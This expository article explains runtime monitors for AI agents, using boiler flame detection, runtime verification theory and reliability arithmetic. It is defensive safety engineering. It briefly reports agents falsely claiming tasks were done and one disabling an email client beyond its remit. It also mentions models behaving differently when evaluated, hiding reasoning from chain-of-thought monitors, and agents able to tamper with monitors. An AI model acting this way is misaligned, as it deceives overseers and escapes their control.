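# Runtime monitors for AI systems: measuring the safety property itself, self-testing and failing safe

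## What a runtime monitor is and the three demands made of it

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system in operation and raises an alarm, or intervenes, when a stated condition is not met. A smoke alarm is a simple example that only alerts people. A nuclear reactor's protection system is more elaborate and can shut the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Companies that run AI systems now use runtime monitors too. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where a developer can attach one: the computing hardware, incoming requests, the model's internal computations, its outputs, and its chain of thought (the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer).

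Every monitor is meant to prevent some harm, and its target property is the condition that is violated when that harm occurs. For a company that lets software answer its mail, a target property might be "no customer data leaves the company". Often the monitor instead measures a proxy, a quantity that usually goes together with the target property and is easier to measure. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Wherever the threshold is set, the monitor can flag a safe case (a false alarm) or pass an unsafe one (a missed detection). The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags, and the missed detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that it passes. If a mail monitor checks 1,000 safe messages and 10 unsafe ones, and flags 20 of the safe ones and 7 of the unsafe ones, its false alarm rate is 2% and its missed detection rate is 30%.

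Safety engineers ask three things of a monitor. It should measure the target property itself, not a proxy. It should reveal its own failures, which usually requires a self-test, an automatic or scheduled check of whether the monitor still works. Without one, a failed monitor looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. Finally, the whole arrangement should be fail-safe, so that loss of power, signal or function puts the system into a state known to be safe. Reactor regulators write the same demands into their rules.

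Testing before release can show that a burner design lights reliably, but not whether the burner in a particular cellar is alight now. With AI, it is even harder to infer from tests how a system is behaving in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment, including field studies, but a runtime monitor in the narrower sense must deliver its result while there is still time to act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey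 of AI systems that control robots and other machines, accordingly calls for five things to accompany each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and whoever has the authority to resolve the event.

### The flame detector in a gas boiler

A gas boiler burns its fuel in an enclosed chamber. If the flame goes out while the valve stays open, gas collects in the chamber, and the next spark can cause an explosion. The target property is that gas does not flow without a flame, except for the few seconds that ignition takes. Siemens's data sheet *Burner controls LME* (2011), which covers controls for small and medium burners, limits this exception to three, five or ten seconds, depending on the model.

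One obvious way to detect a flame is to measure heat. Appliances with a permanently lit pilot flame often use a thermocouple, a junction of two different metals. While the flame heats it, the thermocouple generates a small voltage, enough to power the magnet in a safety valve. But the metal stays hot for a while after the flame goes out, so the valve doesn't shut immediately. *Describe Flame Detectors* (2023), a Canadian trade textbook from the Industry Training Authority BC, gives a limit of 90 seconds, or 20 seconds for gases heavier than air, such as propane. Heat is a proxy that matches the presence of flame nearly all the time, except just after the flame goes out, when the valve needs to shut.

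A flame also conducts electricity, because combustion produces ions. Carbon deposits conduct too, and could cause a false flame signal in the first detectors that used this property. Flame rectification solves this problem by using electrodes of different sizes. The control applies an alternating voltage between a thin rod in the flame and the burner head, whose surface is at least four times larger. The burner head collects many positive ions during the half of each cycle when it is negative, but the small rod collects few during the other half, so the flame produces a net current in one direction. Carbon, or moisture in a cracked insulator, conducts equally well both ways and produces no net current.

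The amplifier in the Siemens controls responds only to this one-way component. A short circuit from rod to earth can carry as much as 300 microamperes of alternating current, a hundred times the 3 microamperes of direct current needed for reliable operation, and the control still locks the burner out. Every sensor is indirect to some degree, and this one detects a current rather than the flame itself. In practice, measuring the property itself means using a reading that very few other things could produce, such as a one-way current between those two pieces of metal.

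Siemens set the threshold for registering a flame at 1.5 microamperes and the threshold for registering its loss at 0.5, so that a wavering flame doesn't flip the reading back and forth. Below about 5 microamperes, a flashing green lamp warns of a poor flame. It makes sense to err towards shutting down, because failing to detect a lost flame leaves unburned gas, while a false alarm leaves the house cold and may require a visit from a technician. Erring this way causes few false alarms, since a healthy flame and no flame give readings that are far apart.

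If the detector sticks at "no flame", the burner stops and somebody notices. The more dangerous fault is a detector stuck at "flame", which has no effect until the flame goes out, and then the gas keeps flowing. CEN's *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2012), a European standard for these devices, calls a flame signal when there is no flame "flame simulation". The control checks for a flame signal before ignition, when the valve is shut and there should be no flame. Any flame reading at that stage blocks the start, and on most of the Siemens models it leads to lockout within 30 seconds. Fireye's *Introduction to Flame Safeguards*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that the cause may be a real flame that should not be there, electrical interference or a faulty sensor. The control doesn't need to distinguish between these, because each is reason enough to keep the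 gas off. Some controls run a similar check on the switch that proves airflow. It must read "no air" while the fan is off, since a switch stuck at "air" could allow ignition without the fan.

This self-test cannot run while the burner is alight, because a true flame and a stuck reading then look identical. The Siemens controls shut the burner down and restart it after no more than 24 hours of continuous operation. This repeats the test, so a stuck detector can go unnoticed for at most a day. Burners that run longer without interruption can use detectors with an automatic internal self-check.

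The gas valve fails safe because it opens only while it receives power and closes by itself when the power stops. A broken wire to the flame rod carries no current, so the control treats it as a lost flame. Siemens has installers test this during commissioning by disconnecting the detector line, starting the burner and confirming that the control will not keep it running. At lockout the control cuts power to the fuel valves, the fan motor and the ignition in under a second, and it stays locked, even through a mains failure, until somebody resets it. Some models try to relight a lost flame before they lock out, which leaves fewer houses without heat but lets unburned gas flow for a few more seconds.

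None of this guards against carbon monoxide, because a monitor covers only its target property. A badly adjusted burner can give off carbon monoxide while the flame signal is normal.

### The same three questions for an agent that answers email

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose a retailer uses one to answer customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order and replies. The retailer needs a target property like "no customer's data goes to anyone who is not entitled to it", which is harder to measure than a flame. "No customer data leaves the company" would be too strict, because the agent has to send customers their own order details.

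A filter that searches outgoing mail for sixteen-digit card numbers measures a proxy. It misses a home address in the middle of a sentence and may flag a long parcel number. The agent's own account of what it has done is also a proxy, and a poor one. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and command-line access, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to break them. Agents disclosed sensitive information, and in several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted this. For example, an agent said it had deleted confidential material that was still accessible. Another case involved an agent that had no tool to delete an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. Because a single success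 is enough for this kind of demonstration, the study shows that such failures occur but not how often. That is still a clear reason to measure effects. A monitor for the retailer should read the mail server's record of what was sent to whom, and compare each recipient with the customer whose data the message contains.

The same study shows why self-tests matter, with an example of a check that can stop without anyone noticing. The software behind the agents wakes each one every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention, and suppresses the agent's reply if there is nothing. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and the owner could not have told an agent with nothing to report from one that had never woken up. These wake-ups were a convenience, not a safety monitor, but a safety monitor designed the same way would have the same fault. The boiler avoids it by producing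 a steady current when all is well and treating the loss of that current as an alarm.

The retailer could copy the boiler's check before ignition by sending the monitor a message that contains an invented customer's data and is addressed to the wrong person, then confirming that the alarm goes off. This would reveal a monitor that has crashed or lost its connection, but it would prove less than the boiler's check does. The flame detector has essentially one dangerous reading to rule out, whereas a classifier that catches one planted message may miss another that discloses the same thing in different words.

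Fail-safe design carries over most easily. The retailer can hold every outgoing message in a queue until the monitor sends a positive signal, so a crashed monitor stops the mail just as a power cut stops the gas. But a stopped queue may not be a safe state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot can do harm by halting while it balances or bears a load. Stopping email is less dangerous, but a held reply may be about a stolen card. If the monitor only alerts a person, the agent may finish before anyone looks. Bengio and colleagues say that the speed of agents makes oversight difficult, and describe controls that require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

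The analogy fits badly in places. A flame is either burning or not, but whether a disclosure is improper can be a matter of judgement. Giving out a delivery address is good service if the recipient is the customer and a breach if he is her former husband writing in her name. The same sentence could be sent in either case, so its wording doesn't show whether there was a breach, and Shapira and colleagues found agents vulnerable to this kind of impersonation. Harm may also appear later. A reply that confirms which bank a customer uses looks innocent when the agent sends it, but may supply the missing detail for a fraud months afterwards, when it is too late for a monitor to stop the reply. Some harms leave no physical trace. A reply can convey the substance of a confidential file without repeating a phrase from it, and if the agent reads a complaint and never passes it on, there is no outgoing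 message to inspect. There are limits to what can be decided from any record of events, and theory can make them exact.

Unlike a flame, a language model can change in response to its detector if its developers train it on what the monitor reads. Bengio and colleagues report that feedback based on a model's chain of thought may lead the model to leave suspicious steps out of its written reasoning while still producing the undesired output.

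Several kinds of evidence bear on how far AI monitors can meet the three demands, and they support different conclusions. A mathematical proof can show that no monitor is possible for a given property, but only for systems that fit the proof's assumptions. Engineering practice with reactors and engines shows which designs work when the property is physical, but not whether they carry over to AI. Accident investigations trace how a protective system failed, often in great detail, but don't show how often such failures occur. Controlled experiments can measure rates because the experimenter plants the violations and so knows the right answers, but those rates may not hold for violations unlike the planted ones. Records from monitors in service come from real use, but they may omit violations that the monitor missed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that an absence of recorded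 harm may reflect limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

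## Theory: which properties can be checked by watching a system run

Proofs about monitors require an exact description of what a monitor receives. Computer scientists call this a trace, the sequence of events that the monitor observes. For the retailer's email agent, a trace might begin "opens a message, looks up an order, sends a reply". The theory usually treats a complete run as endless, because a server or an agent has no planned last step, but a monitor can observe only what has happened so far. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes two sources of uncertainty for a monitor: the run is unfinished, and the monitor usually observes only some of the events in it.

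### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that gas never flows for more than ten seconds without a flame. More exactly, every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning, such as eleven seconds of unlit gas, after which no continuation can undo the violation. A finite trace can therefore refute a safety property, but it usually can't confirm one, because a violation may still occur later.

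A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". No finite trace can refute such a property, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. A complaint that has waited for a year could still be answered the next day.

Adding a deadline turns the rule "every complaint eventually gets an answer" into a safety property. "Every complaint gets an answer within 48 hours" is permanently broken once a complaint goes 48 hours without one. This rule is stricter, because a complaint answered after 49 hours breaks it but satisfies the original. Someone has to choose the deadline without help from the theory.

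### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that a monitor needs three verdicts. It should report "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. One of their examples is a program that must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising. The verdict starts as "inconclusive", then becomes "false" if a thread starts too early or "true" if initialisation finishes first. Either verdict is final, so monitoring can then stop. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report a misleading pass or failure before either event had occurred.

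For some properties, the verdict can stay inconclusive forever. Pnueli and Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 to identify them. A property is monitorable after a given finite trace if at least one continuation leads to "true" or "false". The usual definition requires this after every finite trace. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out a weaker reading, closer to what Pnueli and Zaks seem to have intended, that requires it after at least one. The rule "either the operator signs in first, or the agent keeps checking its inbox forever" is monitorable only on the weaker reading. If the operator signs in first, the verdict is "true" at once. If anything else happens first, no later event can produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a trace that rules out any verdict "ugly", as opposed to good or bad.

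Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formal rules from a survey of specifications for software systems, and 43 of the monitors had a single state that was permanently inconclusive. The rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer also produces an inconclusive monitor, because any trace can continue with all complaints answered or with one ignored forever. The 97 rules came from system design, so the share might be lower among rules that people write for monitoring.

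Monitorability also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect violations. For example, the rule "the agent stays in read-only mode for ever, or a supervisor signs off at some point" is monitorable because a sign-off at any point would show that the rule holds. But if the agent leaves read-only mode without a sign-off, the supervisor could still sign off later, so the monitor can never report a violation. Only a safety property guarantees that every violation shows up in some finite trace.

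### What a monitor can prevent by halting a program

Raising an alarm is easier than preventing the violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. First, such a monitor observes one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. Second, the monitor can't let an unacceptable beginning pass because later steps might correct it, since it can't predict those steps and the program might stop at any moment. Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

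Rules about who may open which file are safety properties. A rule that nobody waits forever becomes one only if it includes a maximum waiting time.

Even then, a monitor may be unable to enforce it. If the limit is 48 hours, halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. If the limit is 1,000 program steps, halting the agent at step 999 does prevent a violation, although the customer still has no answer. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping, where a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else between taking a payment and providing the service, but can't make the seller provide it. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing has not broken the enforceable rule. Shutting down is therefore a suitable fail-safe response for a gas valve but works badly for a system whose duty is to act. Later research proved that monitors can enforce some policies that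 are not safety properties if they can insert and suppress actions as well as halt the program.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives a correct and complete record of the program's steps, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. An agent with command-line access could tamper with the monitor unless it runs somewhere the agent cannot write to.

### A monitor for customer data

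The rule "no message containing customer data goes to an unapproved address" is a safety property, because nobody can unsend a message. The most direct monitor would check each outgoing message's address against the approved list, which is easy, and judge whether its text contains customer data, which is hard.

Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor can similarly track what an agent has read instead of judging what it writes. If the agent has opened no customer data since somebody last erased its working memory, it should have none to disclose.

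The monitor then needs only four kinds of event: the agent reads customer data, it sends a message to an approved address, it sends one to an unapproved address, or its memory is empty after an erasure. It also needs three states: "clean", when the agent has read no customer data since the last erasure; "exposed", when it has read some; and "stopped", when it has tried to break the rule. The table gives the next state for each combination of state and event.

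| Current state | Reads customer data | Sends to approved address | Sends to unapproved address | Memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exposed | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Stopped | Clean |
| Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

In the short trace below, the monitor starts in "clean", the customer's own address is approved, and a courier's is not.

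| Event | New state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent emails the courier | Clean | Inconclusive |
| 2. Agent opens a customer's order | Exposed | Inconclusive |
| 3. Agent emails the customer | Exposed | Inconclusive |
| 4. Memory erased | Clean | Inconclusive |
| 5. Agent opens another order | Exposed | Inconclusive |
| 6. Agent emails the courier | Stopped | False |

The agent does the same thing at events 1 and 6, and only the history differs. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to process event 6 before the mail server delivers the message. The retailer's queue makes this possible. The verdict never becomes "true", because the next message could always break the rule.

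This monitor enforces a stricter rule than the original. The message at event 6 might only ask the courier to come at noon, in which case the alarm is false. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, but also forbids harmless runs; the strictest policy forbids every run.

The monitor can also miss violations if the events are badly defined. "Reads customer data" has to include opening a customer's email or any notes the agent saved before the erasure. "Sends" has to include calendar invitations, file uploads and every other route out of the system. Schneider warns that some of these routes may be hard to find, and missing even one makes the verdicts unreliable.

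A single approved list is also too crude for the retailer, because one customer's data should not go to another customer's address. Instead of the "exposed" state, the monitor can keep a list of the customers whose data the agent has read since the last erasure. The agent may send a message only if the recipient is approved to receive data about every customer on that list. After opening both Anna's and Ben's orders, the agent can't write to either of them until its memory is erased, so in practice it must handle one customer at a time.

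### Secrecy depends on other runs

Suppose a stranger asks the retailer whether Maria Lopez has an account, and the agent replies that it cannot discuss accounts. This reveals nothing if the agent would have given the same reply had she not had an account. But if it would have replied "we have no customer of that name", the refusal confirms that she is a customer. The trace is identical in both cases, so a monitor that judges one trace at a time can't distinguish them. Researchers call properties that relate several runs hyperproperties, and Schneider uses information flow as his example of a policy that no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce.

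Halting a system can even make matters worse, because ruling out some of its runs can break secrecy, though it never breaks a safety property. For example, if a monitor blocks replies only about people who have accounts, a stranger can learn who has an account from the missing replies.

One remedy is a stricter rule about single runs, such as sending the same fixed reply to every question of this kind. Another is to compare runs, for example by asking two copies of the agent the same question, one with Lopez in its database and one without. This would take many repetitions, because language models vary their wording from run to run. It is also closer to a test than to a monitor on live mail. Bollig describes how to decide whether an observer could ever infer that a secret event has occurred, but the method needs a model of everything the system might do, which nobody has for a language model.

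### Events that leave no mark on the trace

Other properties concern a single run but depend on something the monitor does not observe. Bollig illustrates this with a system that emits the same signal at every step, whether or not a fault has occurred. Every observation fits both a faulty run and a healthy one, so no monitor can detect the fault, however much computing power it has. If the system instead changes its signal two steps after a fault, detection is easy. In a third version, the signal always changes eventually after a fault, but there is no limit on the delay, so a monitor will detect every fault but may take arbitrarily long to do so.

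Intent can be invisible to a monitor, like a fault that changes nothing the monitor observes. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person, the mail server's record is the same whether the agent did it by mistake or on purpose. A monitor can still flag the disclosure, which is often what matters, but it can't determine the motive from that record. Reading the agent's chain of thought provides more evidence, but reveals intent only partially.

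Harm that appears later resembles the version with no limit on the delay, and is often worse, because the evidence may never enter the agent's trace. For instance, a fraud that began with a reply naming a customer's bank shows up in the bank's records. A better algorithm would not help, so the retailer would have to collect more observations or settle for a proxy that a monitor can check in time, such as "no reply names a customer's bank".

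### ModelPlex: a monitor with a proof

In a physical system, a monitor that measures the target property directly may report a violation too late, because a collision, unlike some software errors, can't be undone. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for finding a condition to check earlier and proving that the condition is sufficient. It explains the method with a water tank that must not overflow.

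A controller measures the water level *x* in a tank of capacity *m* and sets the flow *f*, anywhere between draining one litre per second and adding one. It sets the flow again within a fixed time *ε*. The tank cannot overflow before the next decision if *f* is at most (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, the rate that would just fill the remaining space in that time. Mitsch and Platzer write this rule and the physics of the tank as a mathematical model. They then use a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the level in the model always stays between empty and full.

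The real tank may differ from the model, so the monitor compares successive readings and checks whether the model could have gone from one to the next. Answering that from scratch would be too slow, because the model contains loops and differential equations. ModelPlex does most of the work in advance. The theorem prover simplifies the question as far as it can, and whatever still depends on actual readings becomes the monitor. For the tank, what remains is simple arithmetic:

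−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*

*x*⁺ = *x* + *f* · *t*

*x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the earlier level, *x*⁺ the later one and *t* the time between them. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of successive readings passes these checks, the latest level is safe too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime with concrete measurements.

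Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9 litres and the controller acts every 2 seconds, so the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, the monitor rejects the command before the valve moves. If it commands 0.3, the level should be 9.6 litres two seconds later. A reading of 9.8 means that the model no longer describes the tank, perhaps because a valve is leaking, and a fallback controller takes over and drains some water. A monitor that checked only for overflow would have raised no alarm at 9.8 litres.

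Mitsch and Platzer simulated both kinds of failure. At four seconds, a check on the controller's commands caught an unsafe flow. At 12 seconds, a small extra inflow began, which that check could not detect because the commands were fine. Comparing readings with the model revealed it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. A larger disturbance might have caused an overflow between readings, so ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that predicts whether a disturbance of limited size could cause a violation before the next check. No guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit.

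ModelPlex is a partial exception to the rule that a monitor should measure the property itself. Its monitor checks something other than overflow, but a proof connects what it checks to overflow, and an ordinary proxy has no such proof. The proof covers the checking logic, and its conclusion depends on the accuracy of the readings and the model.

Suppose the level sensor always reads 2 litres low. The tank contains 9 litres, the sensor reads 7, and the monitor permits the full inflow of one litre per second. Two seconds later the sensor reads 9, exactly as the model predicts. Every check has passed, but 11 litres have gone into the tank and it has overflowed. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors and actuators with errors of limited size. The designer has to state the limit, however, and a 2-litre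 error is harmless only if that limit allows for it.

The proof also doesn't show that overflow was the right hazard to monitor. A tank of scalding water would pass the monitor's check as long as it didn't overflow, much as the boiler's flame detector doesn't detect carbon monoxide.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) narrowed the gap between the proved formula and the running program in *VeriPhy* by carrying the proof through to machine code, and they ran the result on an ordinary ground robot. They also list what users still have to trust, including the proof software's core of about 12,000 lines and the isolation of the monitor's memory from the untrusted controller. They stress that assumptions about the surroundings, such as working brakes and reasonable behaviour by others, matter as much for safety as the control logic does.

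In the customer-data monitor, the definitions of "reads" and "sends" have the same role as the sensors. It would be easy to prove that the monitor's three states follow the table correctly, but no proof about the table would show that those definitions are complete.

Monitors for AI agents cannot look ahead as easily as ModelPlex does. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys "shields", which block any action by a learning system after which a violation could become unavoidable. Computing a shield in advance requires a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. Researchers have built shields that look a limited number of steps ahead in 31 Atari games. An email agent's environment includes the people who receive its messages, and there is no comparable model of what they will do with those messages.

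## Theory: how much protection a monitor adds and what its self-tests are worth

A proof about a monitor's logic applies only while the monitor is running. Monitors can fail without anyone noticing, so engineers also estimate the probability that a monitor has already failed when it is needed. For hardware, this estimate takes one line of arithmetic.

### The chance that a monitor is dead when needed

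A dangerous failure, such as a flame detector stuck at "flame", leaves the monitor unable to act and gives no sign of it. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a technician tests the monitor every *T* hours. Right after a test, the monitor works. After *t* hours, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is almost exactly λ*t* as long as the result is small. This probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

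average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

A "demand" is any event that the monitor should respond to. On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the test interval.

In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand consider a device that has two dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λ*T* is 0.0175 and the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0088, so the device would fail to respond to roughly one demand in 114. They also calculate that the device will pass about 56 yearly tests on average before one finds a failure, so ten clean tests in a row don't justify skipping the next.

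Automatic self-tests shorten the time that a failure stays hidden, often to seconds. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the fraction of dangerous failures that they reveal. Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage*, which follows the international safety standard IEC 61508, divides the dangerous failure rate λ into a detected part, λ × DC, and an undetected part, λ × (1 − DC). If the system goes to a safe state soon after a self-test detects a failure, only the undetected part belongs in the formula. With 90% coverage, the device has 0.2 undetected failures per million hours instead of 2.

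| Tests | Undetected dangerous failures per million hours | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test only | 2 | 0.0088 | 1,100 years |
| Yearly test and 90% diagnostic coverage | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 11,000 years |
| Monthly test and 90% diagnostic coverage | 0.2 | 0.00007 | 140,000 years |

The last column assumes one demand every ten years. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, the accident rate is then the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. A figure of 1,100 years means a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of an accident in any given year, not that the device is expected to last that long.

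This multiplication works only if demands are rare, and IEC 61508 sets the limit at one a year. If a demand comes every day, a failed monitor leads to an accident within about a day, long before the monthly test. The accident rate is then close to the monitor's rate of undetected failures, and more frequent manual tests hardly help. An agent that handles thousands of messages a day may well face demands this often. Automatic self-tests still help if they stop the mail before the next demand.

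The formula also assumes that the test reveals every failure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses made-up figures to show the effect of an imperfect test on a valve that must close in an emergency. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the average probability that the valve won't close when needed is 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months reveals only some kinds of failure, but lowers that average to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests wouldn't bring it below 0.014, because the failures they can't reveal could still go undetected for up to four years.

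The calculation also assumes that repairs are quick or that the system stays in a safe state until they are finished. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a valve in an undersea oil well with eight dangerous failures per million hours, a test every six months and a repair that takes a month because it requires a special rig. Hidden failures contribute 0.0175 to the valve's average probability of failure on demand, and the month-long repair adds 0.0058 if the well keeps producing. Finally, the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is unrealistic for a part that wears out or for software that usually breaks when somebody updates it.

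### Blind spots that a passed self-test does not reveal

λ*T*/2 counts monitors that once worked and have since stopped. A blind spot is there from the first day. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the averaged measure is about an item being unavailable and suits hardware, with its tests and repair times. A software component is better described by a fixed probability of failing on each demand, which stays the same over its whole service life. The IEC definition of diagnostic coverage likewise refers only to hardware failures.

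Suppose the retailer's mail monitor is a classifier that misses 30% of improper disclosures. It crashes without warning twice per million hours, and the retailer sends it a planted message every hour. The chance that the classifier is down when a disclosure occurs is about one in a million. But the hourly test shows only that the classifier is running, so a disclosure still has a 30% chance of getting through.

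Planting a wide variety of messages would reveal some of the blind spots. With enough messages, the retailer could also estimate the missed detection rate, though doing so is its own sampling problem and wouldn't lower the rate.

A classifier learns from examples what to flag, so it has no written rule that an engineer could check for gaps. Its missed detection rate is usually far higher than the probability that it has stopped working, so a high diagnostic coverage figure would be almost no guide to how much protection it gives.

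### Common-cause failure

An obvious remedy for an unreliable monitor is a second one. If either of two identical devices can stop the system, and technicians test both at the same time, the average probability that both are dead is (λ*T*)²/3. For the device with two failures per million hours and a yearly test, this is about 0.0001, some 86 times better than one device alone. (Squaring 0.0088 gives a slightly lower figure. It is too low because both devices are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, shortly before the test.)

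This calculation assumes that the two devices fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault or weakness, such as a shared power supply or the same technician's miscalibration, disables several protections together. A simple model assumes that a fixed fraction of each device's dangerous failures disables all the others. Lundteigen and Rausand apply it to three devices, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, each with one dangerous failure per million hours, a yearly test and a common-cause fraction of 10%. Independent failures contribute 0.00006 to the average probability of failure on demand, and common-cause failures contribute 0.00044, or about 87% of the total. Using three devices instead of one therefore reduces this probability by a factor of about nine, compared with 57 if the failures were fully independent.

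Separate power supplies and separate technicians don't make software failures independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs did not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, because they fail only on the hard inputs.

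A language model that checks another language model may share its blind spots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends that a monitor ideally use different techniques from those used in training, since its main purpose is to catch the failures that training did not remove. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a learned sensor and the component that guards it can suffer a common-cause failure when they depend on similar data, and considers it reasonable to use no machine learning in the guard.

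Even physically separate equipment can depend on the same mistaken assumption. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer managing the fuel produced the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. An independent device measured fuel levels and could warn of a low tank, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same flawed notion of a healthy fuel computer.

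### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case in which engineers may multiply probabilities after all. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, and the system was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail, however long it operates. They leave aside random hardware failures, which engineers can add with the arithmetic above.

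Call the complex system A and the simple monitor B. An accident requires both to fail. If B is perfect, there is no accident. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. An accident then requires A to fail and B to be imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The last step is valid because whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A hard input makes A more likely to fail and may trigger a fault in B if B has one, but it doesn't affect whether B has one. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a random demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

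That 1 in 100 is the probability that the engineers have built a faulty monitor, not the rate at which a monitor misses violations. Of a hundred monitors built with the same care, 99 would never miss a violation, and the hundredth might miss all of them. The bound is an average over the hundred, so an owner's single monitor could do worse than the bound.

In practice, engineers are unsure of both probabilities, and the same discovery can change their view of both. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that somebody misunderstood the requirements, which B shares. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for the probability of a fault that defeats A and B together:

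P(both fail) ≤ *C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced both of the other probabilities to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000 because it cannot fall below *C*. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends against claiming a figure lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

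The argument depends on a believable claim that B is perfect. Simplicity and a machine-checked proof both support such a claim, but a single missed violation in testing disproves it. The probability of imperfection is then 1, and the bound is no better than A's failure rate, as if there were no monitor. A learned classifier is usually in this position from the start. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a possibly perfect one is unlikely in any real application. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" monitor, one whose faults, if any, cause failures extremely rarely. That doesn't cover a classifier that misses 30% of disclosures, or even 1%. Such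 a classifier may still prevent a lot of harm, but its owner has to measure how much.

The three-state customer-data monitor is a better candidate because anyone can check its whole table. A mistake in its definitions of "reads" and "sends" belongs in *C*. A 1 in 20 chance that somebody overlooked a route out of the system would outweigh the rest of the sum.

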